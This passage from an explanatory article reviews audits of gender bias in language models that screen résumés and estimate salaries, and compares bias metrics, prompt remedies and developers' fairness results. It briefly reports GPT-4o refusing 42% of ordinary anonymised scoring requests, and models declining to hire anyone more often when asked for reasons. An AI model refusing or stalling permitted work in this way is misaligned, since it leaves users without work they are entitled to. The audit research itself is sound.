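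Besides the name, the versions differed in how they described the candidate, with words such as "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. To separate the two effects, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and combined each name line, which also contained a title and pronouns, with each style of description. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so this experiment covered four models. The table shows how much the male version of each element raised the salary estimate. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

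| Model | Name line, recruiter | Description, recruiter | Name line, senior expert | Description, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | −0.19%* | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45%* | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47%* | +2.85% |

The résumé's description of the candidate affected the salary estimate in every case, while the name line did so in only half. For GPT-4o-mini, a man's name showed no sign of raising the estimate. Fine-tuning that model to ignore names would probably leave its salary gap in place, because the gap came from how the résumés described men and women.

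These audits show that a result for one hiring decision does not hold for another. A developer who fine-tunes a model until it calls back women and men at the same rate still has to test the salaries it suggests. Results also depend on the form of the answer, since models tend to favour women in forced choices but follow stereotypes in free text.

### Instructions and name removal

Employers who use a model through its developer's website or programming interface often can't fine-tune it, so the audits also tested simpler remedies. Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely. Women's advantage was 0.16 points without the instruction and 0.14 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

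Giving the models the role of a trained, fairness-minded senior expert didn't reliably help either. The salary gap narrowed slightly in three of the five models that Keita and colleagues tested but widened in Llama and Mistral. Gerszberg and colleagues added a reminder about diversity, equity and inclusion to some prompts and asked for reasons in others. Neither change consistently reduced bias, and asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

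Removing the names worked much better in the Japanese study, where it cut a 0.139-point advantage by 0.135 points in the four models the researchers could compare. This result was almost guaranteed, because the paired applications differed only in the name and became identical without it. Real résumés would still contain other clues to gender.

In the test without names, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name. The other models gave different scores to 17% of the identical pairs, even at a temperature of 0.

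### Scores that miss a reversal

A reversed bias can look like success if the score ignores direction or counts only harm to women. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12. Suppose these were the same model before and after fine-tuning. The three ways of scoring the change would give very different results:

| Score | Before | After | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
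| Signed gap | +1.92 | −2.12 | The bias reversed |
| Absolute gap | 1.92 | 2.12 | Slightly more bias |
| Disadvantage to women only | 1.92 | 0 | 100% reduction |

Stereotype scores have a similar weakness. In the Japanese study, women had an advantage in all four jobs: 0.264 for secretary, 0.171 for nurse, 0.207 for finance manager and 0.220 for doctor, in standard deviations of the paired score differences. A stereotype score counts an advantage for women as positive in the first two jobs, which people associate with women, and as negative in the other two. The average would be

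(0.264 + 0.171 − 0.207 − 0.220) / 4 = 0.002

The score would suggest that the models were almost perfectly fair, although they favoured women in every job.

Gerszberg and colleagues compared prompts using a measure that also doesn't show which gender the model favored. They subtracted the p-value of each difference between genders from 1 and averaged the results. A prompt that turned a preference for women into an equally strong preference for men would leave this score unchanged. P-values also depend on the number of answers, so in a large test a tiny gap can get almost the same score as a big one.

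Even a signed gap can hide unequal treatment, because differences that favor men cancel out those that favor women. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the man and the woman different answers in 2,577 pairs (5.4%), almost three times the gap of 1.92 points. Some of those differences may be noise, but each could keep a candidate from getting an interview.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied this kind of instability in nearly a million résumé summaries from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Each summary had three sentences of facts and one assessing the candidate's fit for the job. Changing the name hardly affected the facts but did affect the assessment, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When a language model then made hiring decisions from the summaries, the name could change the outcome without consistently helping any group. An audit should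 therefore report the share of pairs with different answers as well as the average gap, and compare that share with how often answers differ across repeated runs under one name.

### Tests outside hiring

Outside hiring, models differ in the direction of their gender bias. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. In one task, the models attributed childlike sentences about things such as dolls or action figures to imagined writers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed stereotypically masculine sentences to girls more often than feminine sentences to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the opposite, and the other five showed no significant difference. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not significant after excluding three pairs of control sentences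 that stated the writer's gender.

A model can score about the same on feminine and masculine sentences in this task and still follow stereotypes. The score for each type of sentence runs from 0, if the model always gives the stereotypical answer, to 1, if it always gives the opposite. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.075 for feminine sentences and 0.085 for masculine ones, a small difference because it gave the stereotypical answer almost every time.

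A model can also seem even-handed in one task and not in another. GPT-5.5 showed no significant difference on the sentences. But when Bolzoni and Capraro asked whether it was acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, its average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 1.04 if the victim was a woman and 6.10 if the victim was a man. Several other models also rated harming a woman as less acceptable. Three models gave the same rating regardless of the victim's gender, which was always 1 for two of them and always 7 for DeepSeek V4-Flash.

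### Developers' own results

Developers can compare a model before and after fine-tuning because they have both versions. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* summarises a 2024 study of how the company's models answer users with different names. The study tested for bias against users rather than job applicants, since a user might get different advice as Ashley than as Anthony. It covered six models, 66 tasks, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. OpenAI found fewer harmful stereotypes after post-training, the rounds of fine-tuning that turn a pretrained model into a chat model.

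This is more direct evidence about fine-tuning than an outside audit can provide, though the models are now outdated. Post-training changes many things at once, including how well a model follows instructions, so the comparison shows the effect of the whole process rather than of any particular step meant to reduce gender bias. OpenAI also acknowledges that the study focused on English text and common US names, and that information other than a name can affect how the model treats a user.

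The system cards of 2026, in which developers publish test results for new models, mostly compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 still includes a test of fairness towards users. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on a group of tests covering bias, child safety, user wellbeing and other matters. It described Claude Mythos 5.1's results on a similar group of tests as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5. Because these overall results combine bias with other matters, they don't show whether gender bias rose or fell.

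Anthropic also uses BBQ, the question-answering test, but recent models score so close to zero on it that it does not distinguish between them.

### What an audit can attribute to fine-tuning

A paired audit can show that a name changes a released model's answers in a particular task, but not which part of training caused the change. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models first pushed them towards favouring women and minorities and later brought them closer to neutral. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.4-mini also differ in their pretraining text, size and training methods. Hoffstedde and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't determine the cause either.

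To find the cause, researchers would have to give the same paired applications to successive versions of one model, such as the published intermediate versions of OLMo 3. None of these hiring audits did so.

Released models can also change or become unavailable. US export controls interrupted the tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Bolzoni and Capraro could not rule out that the model had changed by the time access returned. For each of two questions, they compared 25 answers from before the interruption with 25 from after it and found no significant difference.

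### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

Researchers disagree about what a fair result would be. Gao and colleagues argue that a system that favours either gender fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. By that standard, a system that favours women fails even if the advantage offsets discrimination elsewhere.

The alternative is to judge a system by how many women and men it selects. In a paired audit, the two standards lead to the same conclusion because the women and men have identical qualifications. They can conflict when real applicants' qualifications differ, for instance if fewer of the women have management experience. An employer who wants more women in management might then welcome a small advantage for them. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models' preference for women may work somewhat like affirmative action, but they don't argue that this makes it fair.

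*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers disclose information about general-purpose models and test them under different conditions, so that people who know the context can decide what to do. Because developers can't foresee every use, the paper doesn't set an outcome target, such as requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other's. An 80% rule would also permit fairly large gaps. A model that called back 50% of women and 44.2% of men would pass with a ratio of 88%, although its gap of 5.8 percentage points would match the largest in the callback audit.

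Keita and colleagues measure departures from equal answers but do not treat every departure as unfair. Some of the descriptions they varied, such as "business leader", could be relevant to a salary. Whether a model should ignore such a phrase depends on whether it describes the applicant's work or only reflects how people tend to write about men.
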